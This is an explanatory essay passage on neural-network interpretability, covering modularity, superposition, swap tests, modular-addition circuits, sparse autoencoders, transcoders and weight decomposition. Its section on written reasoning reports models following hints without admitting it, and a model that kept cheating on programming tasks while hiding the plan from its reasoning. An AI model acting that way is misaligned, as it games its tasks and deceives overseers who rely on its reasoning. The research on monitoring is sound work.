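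Thompson's circuit makes neural networks seem harder to understand than they are. Part of the circuit's memory was apparently a physical property of one chip, so no description in terms of logic gates could be complete. A trained network consists of arithmetic that gives practically the same results on any suitable hardware, so its behaviour can't depend on stray charge. But evolved circuits can be hard to understand even when they don't exploit the physical properties of a particular chip. Layzell also evolved oscillators with a colleague, Bird. According to Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), they found that even the designs that stayed within the rules were often hard to analyse afterwards.

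### Whether search has to produce tangles

A network is modular if its nodes form clusters with many links inside each cluster and few between them. Thompson's circuit was not modular, which did not surprise him because he had done nothing to encourage modules. The essay *Evolution of Modularity* calls the outputs of ordinary genetic algorithms "a mess". Biological networks, however, are often modular, although no designer made them.

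Kashtan and Alon (2005) proposed that changing goals account for part of the difference. They evolved small logic circuits with goals such as "exactly one of X and Y is on, and exactly one of Z and W is on". When the goal stayed the same, the circuits became tangled. When the goal alternated every 20 generations between this one and a version that joined the two conditions with "or", the circuits developed a separate module for each pair of inputs. The two goals share the same sub-problems, so a modular circuit can switch between them by changing the few connections that combine its modules, while a tangled circuit may have to change many connections at once. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) later derived the effect mathematically for a simple model, which also suggests why changing goals can speed up evolution.

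The effect doesn't appear in every model. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* (2015) describes simulated gene networks that faced alternating targets and did not become more modular under any settings tested. The form of the mutations may matter. According to *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, modular goals lead to modular structure when mutations multiply a link's strength by a random number, but not when they add one. Multiplication keeps a link near zero if it is already there, while addition keeps moving it away.

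Evidence from living things is also uncertain. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* (2007) reported that bacteria from more changeable habitats had more modular metabolic networks, but *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?* (2013) called that evidence into question.

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, obtained modules without changing the goal. They evolved networks that took eight pixels as input and reported whether the left half and the right half both contained certain patterns. In one set of runs, selection favoured only correct answers. In the other, it also favoured networks with a shorter total length of connections, though this second pressure applied only a quarter of the time. After 25,000 generations, the median modularity score was 0.18 without the second pressure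 and 0.42 with it. The left and right inputs fell into separate modules in 56 per cent of runs with the second pressure and in none without it.

The networks that evolved with a penalty on connections also performed better. Their median network answered every case correctly, compared with 98 per cent for the median network in the other group. Clune and colleagues then took networks with perfect scores and changed the task from "both halves" to "either half". Those that had evolved with the penalty typically adapted in 3 generations, while the others took 65.

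Clune and colleagues also mapped the best network they could find at each combination of modularity and connection cost. Perfect networks appeared throughout the map, in both tangled and modular regions. This supports Rudin's view that well-organised solutions can exist among the good ones, at least for a task this small. Flint's view that a search for performance alone will not favour them also holds up well in these experiments, but the stronger claim that search must produce tangles is false. Researchers have since applied a pressure similar to the connection cost to language models by training them with most of their weights at zero.

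However, modules alone don't make a system understandable. A visible boundary around a part makes it easier to study but doesn't reveal what its signals stand for. Animal anatomy is surprisingly easy to make out for something that no one designed. A person who cuts open a fish can see a tube that food passes through, bones that give support and muscles that pull on them. Aristotle could see the brain too, but he thought that it cooled the blood. Flint accepts that bodies and trees have subsystems, and suggests that the limited information in a genome may favour them. He still counts neither as comprehensible, because centuries of work have not finished explaining how the parts operate.

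### The same skull from two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares an evolved network and a gradient-trained one that draw nearly the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so running the network for every pixel produces the picture. Because pixel positions are the only inputs, researchers can also draw any unit's activation as a picture and see everything that the unit does, which is impossible for a language model.

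The evolved skull came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 pictures and picked one or more as parents. The software then made new pictures by randomly altering the networks that drew the parents, sometimes adding units or links. The site set no target, so users chose whatever interested them. To make the second network, Kumar and colleagues converted the evolved network into ordinary layers, replaced its weights with random numbers, and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull.

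In the evolved network, the left and right sides match from an early layer onwards, and different units correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the sides match only at the output, after 12 layers of patterns that mostly look nothing like a skull. When Kumar and colleagues varied single weights in the evolved network, one weight controlled how far the mouth opened and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, varying any weight distorted the picture without changing any feature that a person would name.

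They call the trained network's organisation fractured and entangled. It is fractured because separate parts of the network handle what could be a single idea, such as the symmetry of the skull, and entangled because those parts interfere with one another. An image generator would be entangled if the units that changed hair colour also changed the leaves in the background.

People specified less of the tidy network in this comparison, since evolution produced its structure as well as its weights. So how much of a system was designed rather than evolved doesn't determine how readable it is. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the tidiness came from the open-ended way people chose the pictures, not from evolution itself. They expect that evolution towards one fixed target would probably produce the same disorder as in the other network.

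The experiment can't establish that, because the two networks differed in other ways. The evolved one grew gradually from smaller networks, while the trained one started at full size. The evolved network had also already found a neat way to draw the skull, so the test may have favoured it. The trained network might also be well organised along directions that don't line up with single units. Kumar and colleagues checked for this by analysing combinations of units and changing many weights together, and the disorder remained.

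It is harder to tell whether large language models have the same problem. Kumar and colleagues give an example from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. It gave the total of 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers as 9 in all three trials, but the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10 in all three. We would expect this if the model had no single procedure for addition, but six answers about two lists are weak evidence. Later models make fewer such mistakes, but as the skull illustrates, a model can produce correct outputs and still be disordered inside.

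### Search over readable code

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses evolutionary search to find programs in ordinary programming languages. It keeps a collection of programs and their scores. A language model reads some of the better ones and proposes changes, and an automatic test runs and scores each new program. Programs that do well join the collection. Although these programs are evolved, they can look like something a programmer wrote.

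This weakens Flint's argument, because the language model learned from code that people had already divided into named functions, so the changes it proposes are far from a random sample of valid programs. Many candidates are partly factorized from the start, even if the score rewards only performance. But the names and comments in them may be inaccurate. A function called "sort" might not sort, so someone would still have to read it.

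Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve found a short rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources. It says the engineers preferred the rule to a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, partly because they could interpret it, correct it and predict what it would do. Researchers had also learned from a program that an earlier system, FunSearch (2023), evolved for a problem in combinatorics. When they read the program, they noticed an unexpected symmetry in the solution and used it to find better solutions.

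Readable code can still produce a result that is hard to understand. AlphaEvolve, for example, evolved a program that runs a numerical search for ways to multiply matrices. The program found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49, which is one of AlphaEvolve's best-known results. The method is a large table of coefficients, and mathematicians can check that the table is correct without finding a simple reason why it works.

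AlphaEvolve also needs a test that can score each program automatically, so it suits scheduling and algebra better than open-ended conversation. Nobody has yet found readable code that can do what a general language model does. The language models that propose AlphaEvolve's changes were trained by gradient descent, and their weights are no easier to read than those of any other large network.

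## Components and the formats in which they pass information

A trained network has no named functions or labelled values, so researchers have to find its parts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes three steps for reverse engineering an engine, a piece of software or a neural network: dividing it into simpler parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal. If the test fails, researchers may have misjudged what a part does or divided the system in the wrong places.

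### Component, interface and format

A component is a part of a system whose role we can state and test separately from the rest. Its interface is the set of signals through which it and other parts affect each other. A format, such as the cash register's numeral system, is the rule for what each possible value of a signal represents.

The tiger agent's state estimator is a component because a designer can test it without the policy, by giving it sounds. It passes information to the policy as a single number, the probability that the tiger is on the left.

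The designer could keep the single number and change the format. If *b* is the probability, the estimator could send the log-odds instead:

$$\ell = \ln\frac{b}{1-b}$$

An agent that has heard nothing now starts at 0. Each sound from the left adds 1.73 and each sound from the right subtracts 1.73. Two sounds from the left give about 3.47, which expresses the same belief as a probability of 0.97. The estimator now only has to add, but the policy has to change too. After one sound from the left it receives 1.73, which it can't treat as a probability because no probability is greater than 1. Someone who measured 1.73 on the wire between the two parts would need to know the format to tell what the agent believed.

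Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) gives a widely used account of where one part of a system ends and another begins. He called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are much stronger than the interactions between them. One of his examples is a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. If the building starts with warm and cold spots, the cubicles in a room soon reach roughly the same temperature, while differences between rooms last much longer. The temperatures in each room therefore change almost independently of the other rooms over a short period, and over a longer period the rooms affect each other only through their average temperatures.

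An engineer could therefore predict how heat moves around the building from one average temperature per room. If the engineer drew the boundaries through the middle of the rooms instead, heat would cross them quickly and the averages would be much less useful. Simon's criterion depends on the strength of the interactions, so the divisions on a building plan are only a guide. Describing the parts separately is an approximation, because weak interactions between them can add up over time.

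### Why neurons, heads and layers are often the wrong parts

A transformer's architecture is divided into layers. Each attention layer has several heads that move information in parallel, and each feed-forward layer has many individual units, or neurons. Engineers chose these divisions before training, and the learned algorithm does not have to follow them.

Early interpretability research often examined one neuron at a time. Sharkey and colleagues connect this with the neuroscientific idea that the individual neuron is the basic unit of the nervous system. But researchers found that many artificial neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several kinds of thing. Nanda (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, gives the example of a neuron that responds to poetry, card games and poker. Attention heads can be polysemantic too. Layers seem too coarse a unit, and some representations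 may spread across several layers.

The residual stream also makes the layers hard to separate. A later layer receives only the sum of everything earlier layers have added, so layer 3 has no separate connection to layer 7 that a researcher could measure.

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions. A small example has two neurons and three features, A, B and C. The network gives each feature a direction, and the three directions are 120 degrees apart:

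$$A=(1,\,0),\qquad B=(-0.5,\;0.87),\qquad C=(-0.5,\,-0.87)$$

When several features are present, the network adds their vectors. To measure how strongly a feature is present, a later part of the network multiplies each neuron's value by that feature's matching coordinate and adds the results. It then replaces any negative total with zero.

| Features present | Values of the two neurons | Totals for A, B, C | After removing negatives |
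|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

If only one feature is present, the network recovers it perfectly. If two are present, it recovers each at half its true strength, and if all three are present, they cancel out and it recovers none. The scheme works well only if features are rare. If each one is present independently in 5 per cent of inputs, two or more occur together in only about 0.7 per cent.

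The first neuron has the value 1 when only A is present and −0.5 when only B or only C is, so it responds to all three features. Each feature is easy to describe as a direction, but neither neuron represents just one feature. Three directions in a plane have to overlap a lot, but in a space with hundreds of dimensions, a network can fit far more directions than dimensions while keeping them almost perpendicular, so any two interfere only slightly.

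Superposition remains a hypothesis about real networks. Nanda calls it the field's best guess, and Sharkey and colleagues say it is unclear whether the idea is fundamentally correct or merely useful.

### Testing an algorithm by swapping values

After proposing parts and a format, researchers need to check that the network uses them. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) sets out a theory of when a simple algorithm faithfully describes a complicated network. It treats both as causal models, which are sets of variables with a rule for how each variable depends on others. The algorithm might have three variables and the network millions. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network.

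Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks that it adds the first two and then adds the third. The test goes as follows:

1. Write the algorithm with its intermediate value: *S* = *a* + *b*, then output = *S* + *c*.
2. Choose the place in the network that is supposed to hold *S*, such as a group of neurons or a direction in the activations.
3. Run the network on one input, say (4, 6, 9), and record the activations at that place. According to the algorithm, they stand for *S* = 10.
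4. Run the network on another input, say (1, 2, 3), but replace the activations at that place with the recorded ones.
5. Make the same swap in the algorithm. It now adds 10 and 3, so it predicts that the network will output 13.
6. Repeat the swap for many pairs of inputs and count how often the network's output matches the prediction.

Without the swap, the two inputs give 19 and 6, so an output of 13 is good evidence that the chosen place holds the sum of the first two numbers. If it held *b* + *c*, the swap would insert 15 and the network would output 16. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) measures how faithful the algorithm is to the network by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

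The choice of place matters because of superposition. If a researcher swapped the value of the first neuron in the earlier example, the totals for all three features would change. Geiger and colleagues therefore extended the theory to variables spread over many neurons. The researcher re-expresses the activations in a new set of coordinates, then swaps the value of one coordinate. This works best when the directions are perpendicular, so it could not fully separate three features that share two dimensions.

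Geiger and colleagues point out that researchers can measure and change every number in a network exactly, which nobody can do with a brain or an economy. Still, Sun and Toneva note that a match between a proposed algorithm and a network is necessary but not sufficient to show that the network uses that algorithm, partly because several algorithms can fit the same circuit.

### How a network learned to add around a circle

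The best-known attempt to recover a complete algorithm from a trained network concerns modular addition. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. The network had one attention layer with four heads, followed by 512 neurons. The training data contained the correct answers for 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs.

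By their account, the network places each number on a circle. For a modulus *p* and a whole number *k*, called the frequency, the number *a* has the angle 2π*ka*/*p*, which the network stores as a cosine and a sine. Writing *w* for 2π*k*/*p*, the network then obtains the angle of the sum from products of those values:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

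Angles repeat after a full turn, so the network doesn't need a separate step to find the remainder. Finally, it gives each possible answer *c* a score:

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

A cosine is largest when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the correct answer has the highest score.

For example, take 3 + 5 modulo 7, which is 1. With *k* = 1, each step around the circle is about 51.4 degrees, so 3 is at 154.3 degrees and 5 is at 257.1. The cosine of the sum is (−0.90 × −0.22) − (0.43 × −0.97), or about 0.62. The sine works out at about 0.78. These are the coordinates of 51.4 degrees, the position of the number 1. The scores with *k* = 1 and *k* = 2 are:

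| Answer *c* | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

With *k* = 1 alone, the correct answer leads its neighbours by only 0.38. Adding the second frequency raises the lead to 1.60, because the waves both peak at the correct answer and partly cancel elsewhere. The trained network mainly used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

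Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing the network. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a formula with a single frequency. Replacing their activations with the formula's values raised the loss by only 3 per cent and left the accuracy unchanged. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss sharply. Removing everything except those frequencies lowered the loss by 70 per cent, so the rest of the signal had apparently been making the answers slightly worse.

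In this network, which adds numbers modulo 113, the useful components are groups of neurons. For instance, 44 neurons handle frequency 14, and together they pass on a cosine and a sine. This circular format would be hard to guess from the task, since a person would add the numbers and subtract 113 if necessary.

An orderly network can look disorderly if researchers assume the wrong format. Networks that multiply numbers modulo *p* appeared to use every frequency, which suggested that their algorithm was much harder to interpret. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to a method of looking for frequencies that suited addition. Multiplication becomes addition if each number is written as a power of a suitable base. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. When the analysis orders the numbers by these exponents, it finds that the network uses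 only a few frequencies, much like a network that adds.

### How the algorithm formed during training

Nanda and colleagues chose modular addition to study a puzzle called grokking. Their network soon answered every training example correctly but did badly on pairs of numbers it had not seen. After about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training examples), its accuracy on unseen pairs rose abruptly to nearly 100 per cent.

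Because they knew the final algorithm, they could look for signs of it earlier in training. They measured the network's performance using only the five key frequencies, and its performance on the training examples without those frequencies. Up to about epoch 1,400, the network memorised the examples and did not use the frequencies. From then until about epoch 9,400, it depended on the frequencies more and more, although its loss on both seen and unseen pairs hardly changed. Its performance on unseen pairs jumped only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, when it lost the memorised answers.

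The likely cause is weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training. The circular method needs smaller weights than a memorised table, so weight decay favours it. Networks trained without weight decay or a similar pressure did not grok.

Someone watching only the accuracy would have seen almost no sign of the new algorithm for thousands of epochs. But the measurements required knowing which frequencies the finished network used, so they could not have given a warning during the first training run. Nanda and colleagues also had no general way to predict when the jump would come.

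### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with attention fixed to weight every position equally. Both kinds placed numbers on circles. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the networks with ordinary attention used Nanda and colleagues' procedure, which adds angles as a clock does, while those with fixed attention used a different one. They called the first the clock algorithm and the second the pizza algorithm.

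The pizza algorithm finds the point halfway between the two numbers. On a 12-hour dial, the midpoints of 3 and 5 and of 2 and 6 both lie towards 4, while the midpoint of 8 and 12 lies towards 10, directly opposite. All three pairs add up to 8 on the dial, and their midpoints lie on the line through 4 and 10. Each possible sum has its own line, so the network can find the sum by working out which line the midpoint is on. The clock algorithm has to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other, but the pizza algorithm only needs averages and absolute values, which simple units can compute easily.

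The pizza algorithm has a weakness. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the dial, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although their sums differ. The score reflects this:

$$\text{score}_{\text{pizza}}(c) = \left|\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{p}\right)\right|\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

The first factor shrinks to zero as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in a network with fixed attention but not in one with ordinary attention. When they restricted the first network to one circle, the pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in its scores, compared with about 75 per cent for the clock formula. The network's accuracy was 32.8 per cent with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three, because numbers that are opposite on one circle may not be opposite on another.

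Zhong and colleagues could move networks from the pizza pattern to the clock pattern by gradually strengthening the attention. Many networks fitted neither pattern, and only about a third of their successful one-layer networks placed the numbers on circles.

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) disputes the distinction. The researchers examined two of Zhong and colleagues' networks, one labelled clock and one labelled pizza. In both, the signals entering all the neurons that shared a frequency formed the flat disc that results from adding two points on a circle, as the pizza algorithm does. They found the same pattern across hundreds of newly trained networks and concluded that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

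McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, had already argued that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one more abstract algorithm. They compare it to a search procedure that programmers can write with different data structures. In their account, each frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the network outputs the number that belongs to every set. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. For example, if a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

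These researchers agree that, in networks that use circles, the numbers start on circles and the scores peak at the correct sum, but they disagree about the steps in between. If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, Nanda and colleagues' account of how the network forms its products needs revision, though their evidence for the key frequencies still holds. A swap test could easily miss the difference if it swapped only the final cosines and sines, because both a clock and a pizza should then give the answer for the swapped sum. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to test an earlier stage, where the two algorithms would produce different signals.

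Whether two networks use the same algorithm may also be a matter of degree. Sun and Toneva built 600 small transformers to check whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Some sorted the list first, in one of four ways, while others looked for duplicates by counting. Sun and Toneva then compared the networks' internal representations without using a description of either method. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity averaged 0.43 between different sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting. Whether the four sorting methods count as one algorithm depends on how detailed the description is.

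### Written reasoning as an interface

Many language models write out intermediate steps before answering, and these steps become part of the input for what follows. The text carries information from one run of the network's layers to the next. Its format is ordinary language, which people developed long before they trained the model.

Text can also carry much less information than the residual stream. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while the residual stream at one position may contain thousands of numbers. But a model has a limited number of layers, and when a calculation needs more successive steps than they can perform, the model has to write some intermediate results in the text to use them later.

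A model can pass information forward through activations as well as text. When it computes a new token, its attention layers can use activations from earlier positions, so a value may influence the answer without appearing in any sentence. A model could also work out an answer before it begins to write, then produce steps that only appear to derive it.

Researchers can test whether a model uses the text it writes by swapping part of that text, as they would swap activations. Suppose a model adds 3 and 5 modulo 7 by writing "3 + 5 = 8, and 8 − 7 = 1". A researcher changes the first result to 9 and lets the model continue. If it answers 2, it is using the written number. If it still answers 1, it has either noticed the mistake or worked out the answer another way.

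Evidence since 2025 suggests that a model's written reasoning is informative but incomplete. In some experiments, researchers added a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert favoured one option. Models often changed their answer to match the hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. The reasoning tends to be more informative when the model can't do a task without writing down intermediate steps. In those cases, people or other models reading it can often detect misbehaviour that is hard to see from the final output alone.

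Training can weaken this connection. When researchers penalised a model for reasoning that openly described cheating on programming tasks, it continued to cheat but learned to leave the plan out of its reasoning text, which was still in plain English.

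## How far trained language models have been taken apart

The networks that learned modular addition had one task, and researchers who knew some trigonometry could recognise the method. A language model does a huge number of tasks with a single set of weights, and nobody has a list of the algorithms to look for. Some researchers split the model's activations into features, some split its weights into simpler pieces, and others train a new model whose weights are easier to read. Splitting activations has made the most progress on commercial models, but the most complete explanations are of much smaller networks.

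### Splitting activations into features

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to undo superposition. Researchers collect activations from one place in a language model. The autoencoder rewrites each set of activations as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the original activations from that list:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f$$

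Here $x$ is the set of activations, $f$ lists the strength of each feature, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A common training score, which the autoencoder has to make as small as possible, is

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second grows with the total strength of the active features, so the loss is lowest when the autoencoder can rebuild the activations accurately from only a few features. Researchers then read passages in which a feature is active and label the feature.

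An autoencoder could learn the three feature directions in the earlier two-neuron example, but interference could still cause errors when several features are present at once.

Researchers can measure the damage from such errors by replacing the original activations with the reconstruction and running the rest of the language model on it. They can express the damage as the earlier stage of training at which the intact model predicted text equally badly. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) cites a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features for one layer of GPT-4. With the reconstruction in place of that layer's activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as it had after 10 per cent of its pretraining compute.

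Adding features improves the reconstruction, but it also leads to feature splitting, in which several narrow features replace a broad one. In the extreme case, an autoencoder could have a separate feature for every training example and reconstruct each one perfectly, but those features would not help explain how the model handles new examples. A small reconstruction error is therefore not enough to show that the model itself uses the features.

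### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one place in a network but not how the network produced them. A transcoder is trained to approximate the computation of a feed-forward layer by predicting the layer's output from its input. Like a sparse autoencoder, it uses only a few features at a time. Each feature reads one pattern from the residual stream and writes another, so researchers can treat it as a step in an algorithm. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can also contribute to the outputs of later layers.

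In 2025, Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model it released in 2024. Its researchers drew an attribution graph for each prompt. The nodes are the tokens in the prompt, the active features and the possible next tokens. Each link is an estimate of how much one node directly raised or lowered another. The researchers removed nodes that had little effect on the answer and grouped features with similar meanings.

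One prompt called for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to promote the answer "Austin". The word "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test this account, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California instead, and the model's output changed to "Sacramento". This is the same kind of test as swapping the intermediate sum in a network that adds three numbers, and the result is good evidence that the model uses the state as an intermediate step.

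Anthropic's researchers estimated that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They added that even the successful graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

Part of the remainder lies in the error term. A transcoder does not predict a layer's output exactly, so researchers calculate the difference and add it back:

$$e = \text{layer's real output} - \text{transcoder's prediction}$$

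With this correction, the calculation again produces the model's real output. But $e$ is a list of numbers, and nobody has described what it represents. An attribution graph includes the errors as nodes with no links leading into them, so it leaves that part of the model's computation unexplained.

These graphs also do not fully explain why an attention head takes information from one position rather than another, as Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) point out in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. Later researchers traced some of this behavior back to features, but the explanations usually involved many heads at once and were not simple.

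A transcoder is also a different kind of network from the layer it replaces, usually much wider, and it could learn a method the layer does not use. Even if its features are right, they do not directly identify which of the model's weights a developer should change.

### Why the weights between features are hard to read

An attribution graph covers one prompt, but an algorithm should hold for all prompts. Once researchers have a set of features, they can calculate how strongly any feature directly affects any later one by comparing the direction the earlier feature writes with the direction the later one reads. This result, called a virtual weight, is the same for every prompt, so a complete table of virtual weights might seem to be the algorithm researchers want.

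Superposition makes the table misleading. In the example with two neurons, a later part of the network that detects feature B gets −0.5 when only A is present. This happens only because three directions have to share two dimensions, but it could be mistaken for a rule that A is evidence against B. Researchers call virtual weights "interference weights" when they either make no difference to a model's predictions or make them worse.

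*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026) describes how Anthropic researchers looked for interference weights in a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters, small enough to examine in full. They trained a transcoder with 4,096 features on the model and calculated every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and outputs. The model has 5,120 possible inputs (4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions) and 4,096 possible outputs, so the direct path from input to output alone has about 21 million virtual weights. All the paths together have about 331 million, more than 100 times the model's parameter count.

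In one example, the model completes the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after the token "IN". The prediction sums contributions from three paths, none of which ranks "E" first. The direct path ranks " Mrs" first, the attention path "ely" and the feed-forward path "ATION". The model predicts "E" because it is the only continuation that all three paths score fairly highly. Among word endings, "utions" has the largest virtual weight from "IN" on the direct path, but it never follows "IN" in the training data. Reading the largest weights as the model's rules would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion that it had learned to write "INutions".

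The researchers measured each virtual weight in two ways. Its helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when they remove it, so a harmful weight has a negative score. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much the model's predictions change without it, for better or worse. For a weight that leads directly to an output token, this is

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\;\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p\,(1-p)\big]$$

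Here $w$ is the virtual weight, $s$ is how active its source is, $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the token, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over a large amount of text. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5, and about 2,500 times smaller when $p$ is 0.0001. A large weight therefore matters little if it promotes a token that the other paths have already made very unlikely. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is about 1,000 times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". When the researchers sorted those weights by effectiveness instead of size, "E" came second, behind "T".

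The size of the weights was also misleading for a feature that is active at line breaks in computer code. A signal from the attention heads activates this feature when the surrounding text is code. Spaces and line breaks both receive the signal, but large negative weights keep the feature mostly inactive at spaces, so it is active mainly at line breaks. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, but position has little overall effect because it reaches the feature by two paths that almost cancel.

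Many of the 331 million virtual weights could be removed with little effect. Removing the least effective 70 per cent raised the loss, initially about 3.4 nats (the usual unit for a language model's loss), by about 0.01. Removing 85 per cent raised it by less than 0.1. But keeping only 1 per cent, about as many weights as the original model has parameters, made the predictions much worse.

The Transformer Circuits Thread study also estimates how many virtual weights are useful. In a random sample of 7,765, nearly half lowered the loss on average. Counting only those with a statistically clear benefit still leaves tens of millions in a one-layer model. About 2.4 per cent of the virtual weights seem to provide 90 per cent of the total benefit, but these number about 8 million, nearly three times the number of parameters.

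Interference is therefore real, but what remains after removing it is still too long to read. The researchers suspect they described the model in the wrong terms. For example, if the model sorts tokens by language or part of speech, one rule about word endings might replace thousands of weights between individual tokens. They have not yet found such a description.

### Splitting the weights themselves

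Braun and colleagues, most of whose core team works at the interpretability company Goodfire, split a model's weights instead of its activations. Their method is called adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It rewrites each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, which they call subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c\,v_c^{\top}$$

Each subcomponent reads one direction, $v_c$, from its input and writes one direction, $u_c$, to its output. If the input has no component along $v_c$, the subcomponent contributes nothing. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can separate mechanisms that share dimensions through superposition.

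A matrix can be split into such sums in infinitely many ways, so Braun and colleagues set requirements for a split that reflects how the model works. The subcomponents have to add up to the original weights, with a small correction for any remainder. The model should need as few of them as possible for any given input. Removing the unneeded ones, wholly or partly and in any combination, should not change the output.

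The combinations matter because the effects of subcomponents can cancel. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to a neuron's value and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that removes all the supposedly unneeded parts at once would count both as unneeded. But removing only one would change the value. VPD has to count both as needed, because the model uses both.

The same requirement discourages feature splitting. A decomposition could have a separate subcomponent for every training example, each designed to produce the right output alone. The output would be perfect if the software removed all the other subcomponents, but the explanation would be a lookup table. Under VPD's rule, the software can also leave some of the others in place, and their contributions would ruin the output. When Braun and colleagues tried VPD with between half and four times their usual number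 of available subcomponents, it used about the same number each time, whereas transcoders used more features when given more.

During training, an extra network estimates how important each subcomponent is at each position in the text, on a scale from 0 to 1. The software then multiplies each subcomponent by a number between its importance and 1, so it leaves a subcomponent of importance 1 intact but can keep, weaken or remove one of importance 0. Training penalises any resulting change in the model's predictions.

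Two earlier methods from 2025 led to VPD. Attribution-based parameter decomposition used pieces that were each as large as the whole model, so it needed a lot of computation. Stochastic parameter decomposition used the simpler pieces described above and chose at random how much of each unneeded piece to remove. Researchers tested both mainly on toy models, though they also applied the second to one layer of a small version of GPT-2. VPD also searches for the removal amounts that do the most damage, which is why its name includes "adversarial".

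Braun and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They left out the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back, and split the other 24 matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. Only about 10,000 of these were ever noticeably important, and the model needed an average of 205 at each position in the text.

| Version of the model | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
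|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents kept | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded subcomponents weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
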